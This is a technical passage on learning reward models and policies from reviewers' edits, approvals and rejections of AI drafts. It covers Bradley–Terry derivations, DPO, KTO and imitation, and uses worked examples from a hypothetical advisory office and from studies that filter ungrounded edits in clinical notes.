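A log can contain the pair A and B for two reasons. Either the policy wrote A and the user edited it into B, which has probability π(A) × q(B|A), or the policy wrote B and the user edited it into A, which has probability π(B) × q(A|B). The probability that B is the preferred text is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

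P(B preferred to A) = π(A) q(B|A) / [π(A) q(B|A) + π(B) q(A|B)]

Dividing the top and bottom by π(A) q(B|A) gives

P = 1 / (1 + [π(B) q(A|B)] / [π(A) q(B|A)])

The balance equation lets us replace q(A|B)/q(B|A) with π\*(A)/π\*(B):

P = 1 / (1 + [π(B) π\*(A)] / [π(A) π\*(B)])

By the definition of the ideal policy, π\*(A)/π(A) equals e^(−c(A)/β)/Z, and the same holds for B. Z cancels, leaving

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c(A) − c(B))/β)) = σ((c(A) − c(B))/β)

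This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score r(A) = −c(A)/β, so a text scores higher if users are expected to edit it less. Misra and colleagues' printed result omits the division by β, so it is correct only when β = 1.

Suppose the policy answers the same prompt 1,000 times and writes A 600 times, B 300 times and other texts 100 times. Let β = 1, c(A) = 2 and c(B) = 1. The ideal policy then writes B 1.36 times as often as A. If users turn 10% of the B drafts into A, the balance equation implies they turn 13.6% of the A drafts into B. The log will contain 30 edits from B to A and about 82 from A to B, so B is the preferred text in 73% of these pairs. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts 73% for a difference of one point.

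### How real reviewers break the equation

Under the balance equation, any edit that users sometimes make must sometimes be made in reverse, but real corrections often go only one way. A specialist who sees the wrong tax rate will replace it with the right one, and nobody will do the opposite. This violation is fairly harmless because the label still favours the better text. The only consequence is that the data put no upper limit on the difference between the two texts' scores.

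Differences in the effort that edits take do more damage. Suppose the specialists like reports equally well with and without a background paragraph, and the policy writes both kinds equally often. Deleting the paragraph takes ten seconds and writing one takes ten minutes, so the specialists delete it from 20% of the reports that have it and add it to 1% of those that don't. About 95% of the resulting pairs will favour the report without the paragraph. A reward model fitted to these pairs will score reports without it about three points higher, although the specialists have no preference.

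The equation still holds when laziness lowers the probability of every edit by the same factor. If reviewers are half as likely to make any edit on a busy afternoon, q(B|A) and q(A|B) both halve and their ratio stays the same.

The equation also assumes one ideal policy, but reviewers may have different ideals. For example, one reviewer may turn bullet points into paragraphs while another does the reverse. Even if each reviewer's edits satisfy the equation for that reviewer's ideal policy, the pooled edits may not satisfy it for any policy.

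Misra and colleagues also assume that a user has at least probability γ of turning any draft into the best possible answer. Each edit then closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the policy and the ideal one. For long documents, γ is probably tiny, because a specialist who receives a badly organised report will usually correct its errors without reorganising it.

A draft can strongly influence its final text. Dhaipule and colleagues compared human corrections of an older system's translations with the output of a newer model. The corrected text was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of cases, closer to the new model's translation in 23.7%, and equally close to both in the rest.

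The office can't test the balance equation with its log because every prompt appears only once. But it could give some final texts to a second specialist as if they were new drafts. If the second specialist often reversed the first one's changes, the original edits probably reflected personal taste.

### Copying the final text, preferring it or predicting the edit

Misra and colleagues compare three ways to use an edit. A developer can turn it into a preference pair, train the policy to imitate the final text, or train a cost model that takes the prompt and the draft and predicts the edit distance. The table shows all three applied to the office's log.

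| Use of the edit | Training data | What training produces | When the theory favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the final text | 920 final texts, 700 of them identical to the draft | A policy | Users' edits come close to the best answer |
| Prefer the final text | 220 pairs | A reward model, or a policy if trained with DPO | The pairs cover the kinds of text the policy may write |
| Predict the edit distance | 920 distances, 700 of them zero | A cost model, whose negative can serve as a reward | The cost follows a simple pattern |

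Imitation trains the policy to reproduce the final text, so if the reviewer fixed two errors and left five, the policy will learn to make those five. Using the edit as a preference pair only requires that fixing the two errors improved the text.

A model that predicts edit distance can also learn from approvals, since an unchanged draft has an edit distance of zero. This gives the office more than four times as many examples as it has pairs, and the predictions are on the same scale for every prompt. But the 700 zeros are as ambiguous as the approvals they come from. The 80 rejections have no final text, so the developer has to leave them out or make up an edit distance for them.

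The size of an edit is the distance from a draft to the reviewer's edit of that same draft. The distance from a new output to an old final text is much less useful. When Dhaipule and colleagues compared seven ways of training a translation model, the two that most improved quality moved its translations furthest from the old human corrections. This newer model was already better than those corrections in most respects, so improving it further often meant choosing different words.

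A policy trained against a cost model could also learn to produce outputs whose cost the model underestimates. In their theory, Misra and colleagues guard against this by using the highest cost predicted by any cost model that fits the data reasonably well. They acknowledge that this is generally impractical to compute.

### An experiment with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested imitation, DPO and two combined methods on summarisation and email writing. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, simulated the user. The simulated user had a hidden list of preferences, such as a structured email with a professional greeting, which depended on the type of source text. A strong user edited each draft to satisfy the whole list, while a weak user picked only some of the preferences to satisfy each time.

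For each kind of user, they collected 20,000 summarisation examples and 10,000 email examples. They then tested every trained policy for 200 rounds with the strong user, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. A value of 1 means the user made as many word changes as the draft had words.

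| Method | Summaries, trained on strong user | Summaries, trained on weak user | Emails, trained on strong user | Emails, trained on weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

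"Both losses together" adds the imitation loss to the DPO loss in a single training run. "Choosing among trained policies" trains a separate policy with each of the other three methods, then uses the edit costs during the 200 rounds to choose which policy writes the next draft. The untrained policy is the same in both columns for each task, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.49 gives a rough idea of the random variation.

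The results for imitation matched the theory's prediction. For summaries, imitation reduced the cost by almost half when the training edits came from the strong user, but hardly helped when they came from the weak user. DPO did better than imitation in both weak-user settings.

On summaries from the strong user, DPO did worse than no training, with a cost of 1.08 against 0.95. It also did worse when Misra and colleagues replaced the test user with a different language model (0.97 against 0.85). They noticed that policies trained with DPO, alone or with the imitation loss, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. They trimmed the repetition before measuring the cost, but the repetition suggests that DPO training had damaged the policy's writing.

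For summaries, combining the two losses worked much better than using either alone. Berger and colleagues found a similar advantage with real translators' edits. Their models scored best on automatic measures of translation quality when trained first to imitate the final texts and then on the preference pairs. Imitation alone usually made the drafts more probable as well as the final texts, because the two were so similar. The preference loss then widened the gap between their probabilities.

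Misra and colleagues trained only policies. They left out the cost-based method because it was hard to implement, and they didn't train a separate reward model on the pairs, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what a reward model would learn from the office's 220 pairs. The simulated users also never got tired, and they provided at least 45 times as many examples as the office has edits.

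### Learning from edits that are merely improvements

Coactive learning is an older theory of learning from users' corrections. It requires only that a correction improves on what the system proposed. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to language models with an algorithm called CoRLL.

They measure the quality of an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. With R for the text's true value to the user, an edit is α-informative if

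R(final text) − R(draft) ≥ α × [R(best text) − R(draft)] − ξ

The term ξ allows for edits that improve the text too little or make it worse. Suppose the draft is worth 6, the final text 8 and the best possible text 14. With ξ = 0, the edit is α-informative for any α up to 0.25, because it gains 2 of the 8 points available.

From this, Tucker and colleagues derive a limit on how far the system's drafts fall short of the best text on average:

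average shortfall ≤ (average ranking loss + average ξ) / α

The proof depends on the system always showing the user its highest-ranked output. If the user improves the draft, the system must have ranked the two texts wrongly, and the ranking loss is the size of the improvement. As the system learns to rank better, the user has less to improve. Less informative edits slow this down, since halving α doubles the limit, but don't prevent it.

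In CoRLL, the policy generates one or more outputs, and the user receives the one with the highest implicit reward. The user's improved version and the draft form a preference pair, and the policy takes a DPO training step after each batch of pairs, typically 64. The guarantee therefore applies to a system that keeps learning as new edits arrive, not to a reward model that a developer trains once on an existing log.

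Tucker and colleagues also used simulated users. In one experiment, a better-trained "expert" model rewrote only the end of each draft, and the policy improved even when the expert changed just the last five tokens (words or parts of words). In another, the expert wrote a complete, better answer. For summaries, GPT-4 chose the resulting policy's output over the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a policy trained on ordinary comparisons between two of its own outputs. For a general assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%.

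These win rates barely changed with noisy feedback, although by the end more than 35% of the summary labels and 45% of the assistant labels were wrong. Many of the wrong labels were probably close calls, because they occurred when none of the expert's attempts was better than the draft and the simulation still used the best attempt as the preferred text. The result is therefore limited reassurance about real logs, where errors can be systematic. Reviewers who delete paragraphs because deleting is easy, for example, make errors that all favor shorter text, and a larger log would only reinforce them.

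### What small edits leave unsaid

A pair in which the two texts differ by a few words is informative about those words and little else. Suppose a simple reward model scores a report by adding up points for accuracy, tone and structure:

r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × tone + w₃ × structure

If an edit changes only the tone, accuracy and structure are the same in both texts and cancel out of the difference in scores. The pair therefore gives a gradient on w₂ but not on w₁ or w₃. If all 220 edits changed only the tone, the model would learn nothing from them about structure. Real reward models are neural networks that don't separate qualities so neatly, so training on these pairs might change how they score structure, but the pairs contain no evidence of whether that change is right.

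Applications use reward models to compare texts that differ far more than a draft and its edit. In best-of-n selection, the outputs may reach different conclusions or leave out different facts. Reviewers rarely make changes that large and are more likely to reject the draft, which leaves no edited version to pair with it.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues provide the best evidence for using pairs whose answers differ only slightly. They had GPT-4 Turbo minimally revise answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained the Llama model on 32,000 pairs of original and revised answers. With a loss designed to make the better answer more probable, the model's score on a set of hard questions rose by up to 7.65 points. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote new answers from scratch instead, the same loss lowered the score. This is probably because minimal revisions introduce fewer irrelevant differences,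 which makes the relevant ones easier to learn.

But these revisions were only relatively small. On average, the original and revised answers shared 43% of the distinct tokens that appeared in either, whereas users in Yao and colleagues' study changed about 6% of the words. The benefit also depended on the loss, since DPO raised the score by at most 0.55 points on the same revisions and questions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't test a reward model, so their result doesn't show that training on small edits helps a reward model choose between very different texts.

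Even after training on edits, a model can fail to rank many edited texts above their drafts. Berger and colleagues tested their German translation model on pairs it had not trained on. It gave the edited translation a higher average probability per token than the draft in 58% of pairs before training and 70% after their best method, which used 7,000 training examples.

The problem grows when the organisation replaces the policy. The old pairs describe the faults of old drafts, and the new policy may no longer have those faults. Dhaipule and colleagues used DPO to train a newer translation model on corrections of the older system's output. The share of Hindi translations that passed all seven quality checks fell by 0.4 percentage points, which is within random variation, while imitation raised that share by 1.8 points.

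Their own method raised it by 14.9 points. The method makes both the draft and the final text less probable, the draft more so, and discourages the model from moving away from its own earlier answers. So the old edits were still useful for showing which faults to avoid, even though the final texts were no longer good examples to follow.

A reward model trained on the office's edits would also need some pairs in which the two drafts differ more. The office could generate two new drafts for some of its old prompts and ask a specialist which is better. This takes extra work, but it produces the kind of comparison the reward model will later have to make.

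## Edits that should be filtered out before training

Some of the office's 220 edits would make bad training examples even if they all improved the reports, because they add information the AI model didn't have. Suppose a client mentions on the phone that she will retire in March, and the specialist adds this to the AI's draft. The model received only her written request and a source file, neither of which includes the date. Training it to imitate the final text can teach it only that reports like this one contain a retirement date, so it may invent one for the next client.

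A personal edit, which follows one reviewer's habits, causes a milder problem than an ungrounded edit. If one specialist always changes "a year" to "p.a.", the final text suits that specialist, but a colleague may prefer the draft.

### Why clinicians change AI drafts

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where many clinicians use AI scribes, which record a patient's visit and draft the medical note. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians who used one. The scribe works from the audio, so it misses anything that nobody says. If a patient points to a rash, the recording doesn't capture its location, so some clinicians now say it aloud. Others wanted the scribe to have access to the patient's chart.

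Clinicians made many edits for reasons unrelated to missing information. Of the 30 clinicians, 25 mentioned editing for billing, legal or evidential reasons, such as changing "due to diabetes" to "likely due to diabetes". Some wanted to control how wordy their notes were.

A developer can't reliably recover these reasons from the text. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes and divided the changes into 713 units. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders and 27% involved medication. In one example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg", both twice a day. The clinician may have said the dose during the visit or known it from the chart, and only a comparison with the recording could show which.

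### Sorting edits on three axes

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Actionable Feedback*, using AI-drafted notes and clinicians' edits from 30,000 patient encounters in more than 50 specialties. They estimated that over 45% of the notes contained at least one ungrounded edit.

The estimate depends on a small manual check. A language model flagged 57% of the notes for ungrounded edits. A researcher then reviewed 20 encounters and found that the flag was right in 80% of them, so the estimate is 80% of 57%, or 45.6%. With a sample of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, which would put the share of notes between 32% and 54%. The calculation also leaves out ungrounded edits that the language model missed.

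Customer support has a similar problem. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) checked 2,760 replies from human operators to customers. The AI agent's knowledge base and tools supported 74.8% of the factual claims, but about 45% of the replies contained at least one claim or question that these sources couldn't resolve. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records.

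Jeong and colleagues classify edits on three axes:

- **Clinical or non-clinical.** A clinical edit changes the medical content, for example by correcting an error, adding an omission or making a diagnosis less certain. A non-clinical edit changes only format or style.
- **Grounded or ungrounded.** A clinical edit is grounded if the AI model's inputs explain the change. An ungrounded edit may be perfectly true, but the model had no way to work it out.
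- **Global or personal.** Most clinicians would make a global edit if they had the same draft and the same notes. A personal edit reflects the preferences of one clinician or a small group.

They based these axes on the 30,000 encounters and on earlier research, including Guo and colleagues' comparison of drafts and final notes and *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Outside medicine, "clinical" could be renamed "substantive".

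Deletions can also be ungrounded. A specialist might remove an accurate summary of the client's request because the client has since changed her mind. The summary was right given the draft's inputs, but a preference pair made from this edit would train the reward model to penalize it.

### Undoing part of an edit

If the office discarded every report with an ungrounded edit, it would lose about 99 of its 220 pairs at the medical rate, along with any good corrections in them. Jeong and colleagues instead divide each edit into atomic edits. An atomic edit is the smallest change that a single intention explains, even if it affects several places in the text.

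Suppose the AI model receives the client's request and a file that lists the fund's charge as 0.57%. It drafts:

"The client could raise her pension contributions. The fund charges 0.75% a year."

The specialist changes this to:

"The client should raise her pension contributions before she retires in March. The fund charges 0.57% p.a."

This contains three atomic edits:

| Change | Reason | Label |
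|---|---|---|
| "could" becomes "should", and "before she retires in March" is new | The phone call | Substantive, ungrounded |
| 0.75% becomes 0.57% | The source file | Substantive, grounded, global |
| "a year" becomes "p.a." | The specialist's habit | Non-substantive, personal |

Undoing the ungrounded edit gives "The client could raise her pension contributions. The fund charges 0.57% p.a." Undoing the personal edit too changes "p.a." back to "a year", so the filtered text differs from the draft only in the charge. A developer can label this text as better than the draft, and a reward model that has the source file in its input can learn to check the charge against that file. If the phone call had been the only reason for editing, the filtered text would be identical to the draft, and the developer would drop the pair.

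Grouping changes by reason also keeps the text coherent. If the filter removed the retirement date but left "should", the report would contain a firm recommendation without the fact that supports it.

Jeong and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the draft, the final text and all the notes that the drafting model had received, and had it find and label the atomic edits. To undo an edit, their method removes added text, restores deleted text or puts back the original wording. GPT-5.5 then repairs any broken sentences, although skipping this step made little difference in a test with one model.

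They compared the labels with experts' judgements:

| Axis | GPT-5.5's labels that matched the experts' |
|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% (18 of 24) |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 78% (117 of 150) |
| Global or personal | 52% (13 of 25) |

The figure for grounding comes from edits to one model's drafts. For edits to two other models' drafts, the figures were 80% and 75%. The result in the last row is much weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.5 labelled 13 of those 25 edits global and 12 personal, and random labels in the same proportions would also have matched about half the time. The experts often disagreed with each other about whether an edit was global or personal, too.

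### Training on raw and filtered edits

The real edits were private, so Jeong and colleagues built a dataset that anyone with access to the underlying hospital records can study. It covers 5,821 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public research database. Three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, drafted a summary of each patient's stay from earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written, first in content and then in style. The edits are semi-synthetic because a language model made them using information from clinicians. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged all of them reasonable.

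Jeong and colleagues then trained each model to imitate the edited summaries, with or without filtering. Raw edits brought all three models closer to the clinicians' summaries but made their output significantly less faithful to the notes on all three measures of grounding. For one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, they also varied how many of the ungrounded edits they undid:

| Training data | Match with clinicians' medical terms (0 to 1) | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy rating (1 to 5) |
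|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.39 |
| Raw edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits undone | 0.382 | 78.3% | 2.21 |
| 50% undone | 0.372 | 81.1% | 2.40 |
| 75% undone | 0.376 | 82.8% | 2.72 |
| All undone | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.32 |

Undoing all the ungrounded edits kept about 93% of the improvement in matching clinicians' terms and recovered most of the lost grounding. The rows in between suggest that an imperfect filter still helps. But Jeong and colleagues chose at random which edits to leave in, whereas a real filter would probably miss the most plausible additions, which readers may be least likely to question.

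The percentages also don't account for summary length. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training, 280 after training on raw edits and 220 after training on grounded edits. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the model trained on grounded edits makes more than twice as many unsupported claims per summary as the untrained model, despite a similar rate, and the model trained on raw edits makes about six times as many.

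Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for 10 admissions without knowing which model had written them. In 8 cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better grounded than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained only on grounded edits was better than the untrained model in 3 cases, equal in 6 and worse in 1. The model trained with personal edits removed as well was better than the untrained model in 5 cases, equal in 1 and worse in 4. Ten admissions are too few to compare the two filters, but the result for raw edits agrees with the automatic measures.

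The semi-synthetic edits were much larger than many real ones. They increased the average length of Qwen's drafts from 107 to 305 words, while the doctors and scribes in Yao and colleagues' study changed only about 6% of the words. Real logs may therefore contain less ungrounded text per draft, and training on raw edits may do less harm. Notes missing from MIMIC-III may also have supported some of the details that appeared ungrounded.

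The results also depend somewhat on which model does the filtering. GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and sorted them, which may have made sorting easier. When Jeong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort and undo the same edits, Qwen's accuracy rating recovered only to 2.85, still far better than 1.94 with no filtering.

### What a reward model would probably learn

Jeong and colleagues trained policies by imitation, so their results don't directly show what would happen to a reward model. A policy trained on raw edits learns to write unsupported details. Based on the training loss, a reward model trained on the same edits would likely learn to give those details higher scores.

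Suppose that in 99 of the office's 220 pairs, the specialist added a detail that the AI model was never given, and in 30 others, the specialist deleted a detail that the AI model had invented. The reward model can't easily tell the two kinds of detail apart, because its input supports neither. Across these 129 pairs, the text with the unsupported detail is the preferred one 77% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the texts, a fitted Bradley–Terry model would add about 1.2 points to a text's score for such a detail. Best-of-n selection would then favour outputs with invented dates and figures.

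The direction of the effect depends on whether reviewers more often add unsupported details or delete them. If they deleted invented facts in 99 pairs and added private knowledge in 30, the same reward model would score unsupported details at −1.2 points. An office whose AI system often invents facts might therefore get a useful reward model even without a filter.

Experiments with simpler reward models support part of this reasoning. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained reward models to predict whether an answer to a factual question was correct. When all the training answers that the model lacked the knowledge to judge were correct, it gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including wrong ones. When all such training answers were wrong, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores. Unfiltered edits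 could have a similar effect, because details that the reward model can't check would mostly appear in the preferred text. But Kang and colleagues labelled each answer separately, so the comparison is only approximate.

Stoianov and colleagues provide closer evidence from reinforcement learning, although they calculated rewards with a formula instead of training a reward model on preferences. The formula rewarded an AI support agent for covering the claims in a human operator's reply and for making statements that its sources supported. A language model judge then checked the agent's text answers for hallucinations, which included unsupported statements and rule violations. It flagged 39.1% of the answers when all the operator's claims counted towards coverage, and 32.5% when only verified claims counted.

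Filtering alone was not enough, however. When Stoianov and colleagues rewarded only coverage of verified claims, the judge flagged 76.7% of the answers, because nothing discouraged the agent from adding unsupported claims. Filtered preference pairs may have the same gap, since they no longer reward unsupported details but don't necessarily penalise them. A developer could add pairs in which the worse text is an approved draft with an invented detail inserted, or check grounding separately.

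Sometimes the better solution is to give the AI model the missing information. Stoianov and colleagues used unverified claims to find gaps in their agent's knowledge base and tools, which staff then worked to fill. If the office stored notes of phone calls and included them in the AI model's input, the retirement date in future reports would be grounded in that input. The developer could also keep an old edit by adding the call notes to its prompt, provided future prompts will include such notes too.

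### When personal edits are worth keeping

Filtering can make outputs worse in some ways. In Stoianov and colleagues' comparison, restricting coverage to verified claims reduced the share of cases in which the agent addressed the customer's need from 72.6% to 68.3%. Jeong and colleagues found that removing personal edits as well as ungrounded ones gave Qwen and Llama their best grounding scores but made the output less similar to clinicians' summaries. Qwen's word-overlap score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.270 to 0.238, and the other two models' scores fell by similar amounts.

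Part of the drop in similarity may reflect the loss of useful content. GPT-5.5 was no better than chance at identifying personal edits in the small expert check, so the stricter filter probably also removed improvements that most clinicians would want. An edit that looks like a matter of taste can follow a professional rule. One clinician told Guo and colleagues about writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection.

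A developer needs personal edits when the system serves one person. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected replies from three clinicians to each of 40 patient messages. They estimated that using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would reduce editing by only 24%. Their best AI models reduced it by about the same amount, 25% to 26%, and they concluded that further progress requires adapting models to individual clinicians. The estimate assumes that clinicians would edit every draft until it matched the reply they would have written from scratch. Busy reviewers often accept drafts that fall short of that, so the real reduction could be larger.

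The office could leave personal edits out of the training data for a shared reward model and save them, with the reviewer's name, for adapting drafts to that reviewer. It can identify them from the review log without relying on a language model. If one specialist changes "a year" to "p.a." in nearly every report and the other three never do, the change is probably a personal habit.

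## Learning from approvals and rejections that have no paired output

Each of the office's 220 edits provides two texts for the same prompt, but each of its 700 approvals and 80 rejections provides only one, because every draft in the log answers a different request. A developer can either obtain a second draft to compare with each unpaired one or train the reward model on single drafts labeled as approved or rejected.

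### Why approved and rejected drafts make bad pairs

Suppose the office handles two kinds of request. Annual statements are routine, and the specialists approve 600 of these drafts and reject 20. Pension transfers are harder, and the specialists approve 100 and reject 60. A developer pairs every approved draft with every rejected one and labels the approved draft as better:

| Approved draft | Rejected draft | Number of pairs |
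|---|---|---|
| Statement | Transfer report | 36,000 |
| Transfer report | Statement | 2,000 |
| Statement | Statement | 12,000 |
| Transfer report | Transfer report | 6,000 |

A reward model can order most of these pairs correctly without using anything the AI system wrote. If it gives every statement one score and every transfer report a lower one, it gets 36,000 pairs right and 2,000 wrong, and ties on the other 18,000, for an accuracy of about 80% if a tie counts as half right. The Bradley–Terry loss would push the gap between the two scores to log(36,000/2,000), or about 2.9. This model has learned only which requests are easy, so in best-of-n selection, where the outputs all answer the same request, it would give every output the same score.

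Pairing only drafts of the same kind removes this shortcut, but one pension transfer can still be much harder than another.

ROC-AUC, a common measure of accuracy, has the same flaw. It is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen approved draft above a randomly chosen rejected one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. In this log it averages over the same 56,000 pairs, and the model that ignores the drafts gets 0.80. To measure whether a reward model can judge drafts, the office needs a test set with several judged drafts for each prompt.

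### Getting a second draft for the same prompt

If a reviewer rejects a draft, asks for another and approves it, the two drafts form a valid pair. The office's log has no retries, but the office could run the policy again on the 80 rejected requests and have its specialists review the new drafts. If they approved 50, the office would gain 50 pairs. Reading all 80 drafts, at 900 words each, would take about five hours.

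Both drafts in a pair must have the same prompt. If the reviewer typed "mention the tax deadline" before the retry, the model wrote the second draft with information it lacked for the first. A developer can keep such a pair by adding the instruction to the prompt for both drafts, since the first draft is the worse answer to that longer prompt. The reviewer must also have rejected the first draft for its quality, not because it was unneeded or badly timed.

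The later draft also wins every one of these pairs, so if the office replaced its policy between the two drafts, the reward model can learn to favour the new policy's style. It is safer to generate new drafts for a random sample of requests, including some whose original drafts were approved. A specialist then compares the old and new drafts in random order, without knowing which is which, and will sometimes prefer the old one.

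Asking for a comparison also produces more pairs than asking for two separate approvals or rejections. If a specialist approves a share p of drafts, two independent drafts get different labels, and so form a pair, with probability 2p(1 − p). That is about 6% for statements and 47% for transfer reports. The true figures are probably lower, because for some requests the specialist would reject every draft. An office that can only collect single labels should therefore spend its reading time on the hard requests.

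### Training on one label at a time

In the choice model, a reviewer who isn't going to edit approves a draft if it is worth at least as much as discarding it. An approval or rejection is thus a comparison between the draft and nothing. If we set the score of discarding to 0, the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(approved) = σ(r)

and the loss is −log σ(r) for an approved draft and −log σ(−r) for a rejected one. This is logistic regression with a neural network supplying the score. A draft that scores 2.2 has a 90% chance of approval. The zero point, which is arbitrary in pairwise training, now marks the drafts with an even chance. The extra assumption is that discarding a draft is worth the same for every request, which is doubtful if some clients are waiting for an answer and others aren't.

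This model will also learn that statements are easier. With no other information, it will score statements at log(600/20), or 3.4, and transfer reports at log(100/60), or 0.5. The gap is 2.9 points, as before, but here it correctly predicts what the specialists will do. It cancels out in best-of-n selection and helps decide which drafts need the closest review. But the model may learn little else. The log never shows two decisions on the same request, so anything the model learns about drafts must come from comparing similar requests.

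With several ratings per prompt, a model can learn both to compare responses across prompts and to rank responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on prompts that each had four rated responses. They trained some models only on the rating differences within a prompt, and others to match each prompt's average rating as well. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models also trained on the average selected responses rated 0.12 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, when choosing among responses to all the prompts together. Within a prompt, they ordered 75.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the models trained only on differences.

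Single labels from a log are also unbalanced. Of the office's 780 approvals and rejections, 90% are approvals, so a model that always predicts approval is right 90% of the time. Developers usually correct for this by multiplying the loss on each rejection by 700/80, or 8.75, which gives both labels the same total weight. This lowers the scores by about log 8.75, or 2.2 points, which developers have to add back before converting scores into approval probabilities.

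Weighting can't add information, however. The office still has only 80 rejections. If clear failures caused about a third of them, as in Peralta and colleagues' sample of pull requests, fewer than 30 are reliable examples of a bad draft.

### Why a classifier can learn to rank

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, connect single labels to pairs with a short proof. Let a be the score of an approved answer and b the score of a rejected answer to the same prompt. Then

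(1 + e^−a)(1 + e^b) = 1 + e^−(a−b) + e^−a + e^b

The logarithm of the left-hand side is the sum of the two single-label losses. The logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right is the pairwise loss. The remaining terms are positive, so the sum of the single-label losses is always larger than the pairwise loss, and training that drives that sum towards zero also drives the pairwise loss towards zero. Jung and colleagues prove this for DPO, but the algebra holds for scores from any source.

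With scores a = 2 and b = 1, the single-label losses add up to 1.44 and the pairwise loss is 0.31. Subtracting the same number from both scores doesn't change the pairwise loss, but it can bring the single-label total closer to it. The best number to subtract is the midpoint of the two scores, here 1.5, which reduces the total from 1.44 to 0.95. Jung and colleagues call this a reward shift. An explicit reward model can learn the shift by itself if its scoring layer includes a constant term.

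The proof requires an approved and a rejected answer to the same prompt, or at least approvals and rejections from the same mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues point out that real feedback rarely meets this condition. If an assistant writes well but codes badly, most approvals will come from writing prompts and most rejections from coding prompts. They correct for this mismatch by weighting each rejection by how common its kind of prompt is among the approvals relative to the rejections. To estimate the weights, they train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the answer was approved or rejected.

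In the office, statements make up 86% of approvals and 25% of rejections, so each rejected statement gets a weight of 3.4 and each rejected transfer report gets 0.19. With these weights, the approval rate is the same for both kinds of request, so telling them apart no longer helps the reward model predict approval. But the 60 rejected transfer reports, which are the office's main evidence about its hardest work, count as only 11. The uneven weights also make the 80 rejections about as informative as 27 equally weighted ones. The software for this method described in Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* keeps the weights between 0.5 and 10 by default, so the 60 reports would count as 30.

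### KTO and binary classifier optimisation

Two well-known methods train a policy directly on single labels, as DPO does on pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, named after the psychologists behind prospect theory. According to that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and are more sensitive to losses than to gains.

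KTO's score r is the same log-ratio that DPO uses. The loss is

- for an approved output: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]
- for a rejected output: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

The reference point z measures how far the policy has moved in general. KTO estimates it by matching each prompt with the output for a different prompt in the same batch, averaging r over these mismatched cases, and replacing a negative average with 0. If training raises the probability of an approved output in a way that also makes mismatched outputs more probable, z rises and the loss doesn't fall.

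The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unbalanced labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the approvals 1 to 1.5 times that of the rejections. With λ_D at 1, the office would set λ_U between 5.8 and 8.75. The researchers suggest giving rejections more weight where avoiding bad outputs matters most, for example in preventing toxic language.

Unlike logistic regression, KTO gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the policy's current score. Take an approved draft for which β(r − z) is −4, so the policy rates it as very bad. The gradient of the logistic loss on it is 0.98, close to the maximum, while KTO's is 0.018. The small gradient is useful if the reviewer approved the draft without reading it, and harmful if the draft is good in a way the policy hasn't yet learned. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the second risk. *Reference-Free Rating of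 LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that for an ordinary classifier, KTO reduces to a variant of logistic regression that reduces the weight of contradictory labels in this way and has a separate weight for each label. A developer could therefore use the same loss for an explicit reward model.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO needs pairs by keeping only one output for each prompt in a public dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full set of pairs. The difference is within the margin of error, but KTO used 72% less data. In another test, they discarded 90% of the approved outputs, and KTO still did better than DPO. The office instead has many approvals and few rejections. The labels in both tests also came from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so easy prompts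 didn't supply most of the approvals.

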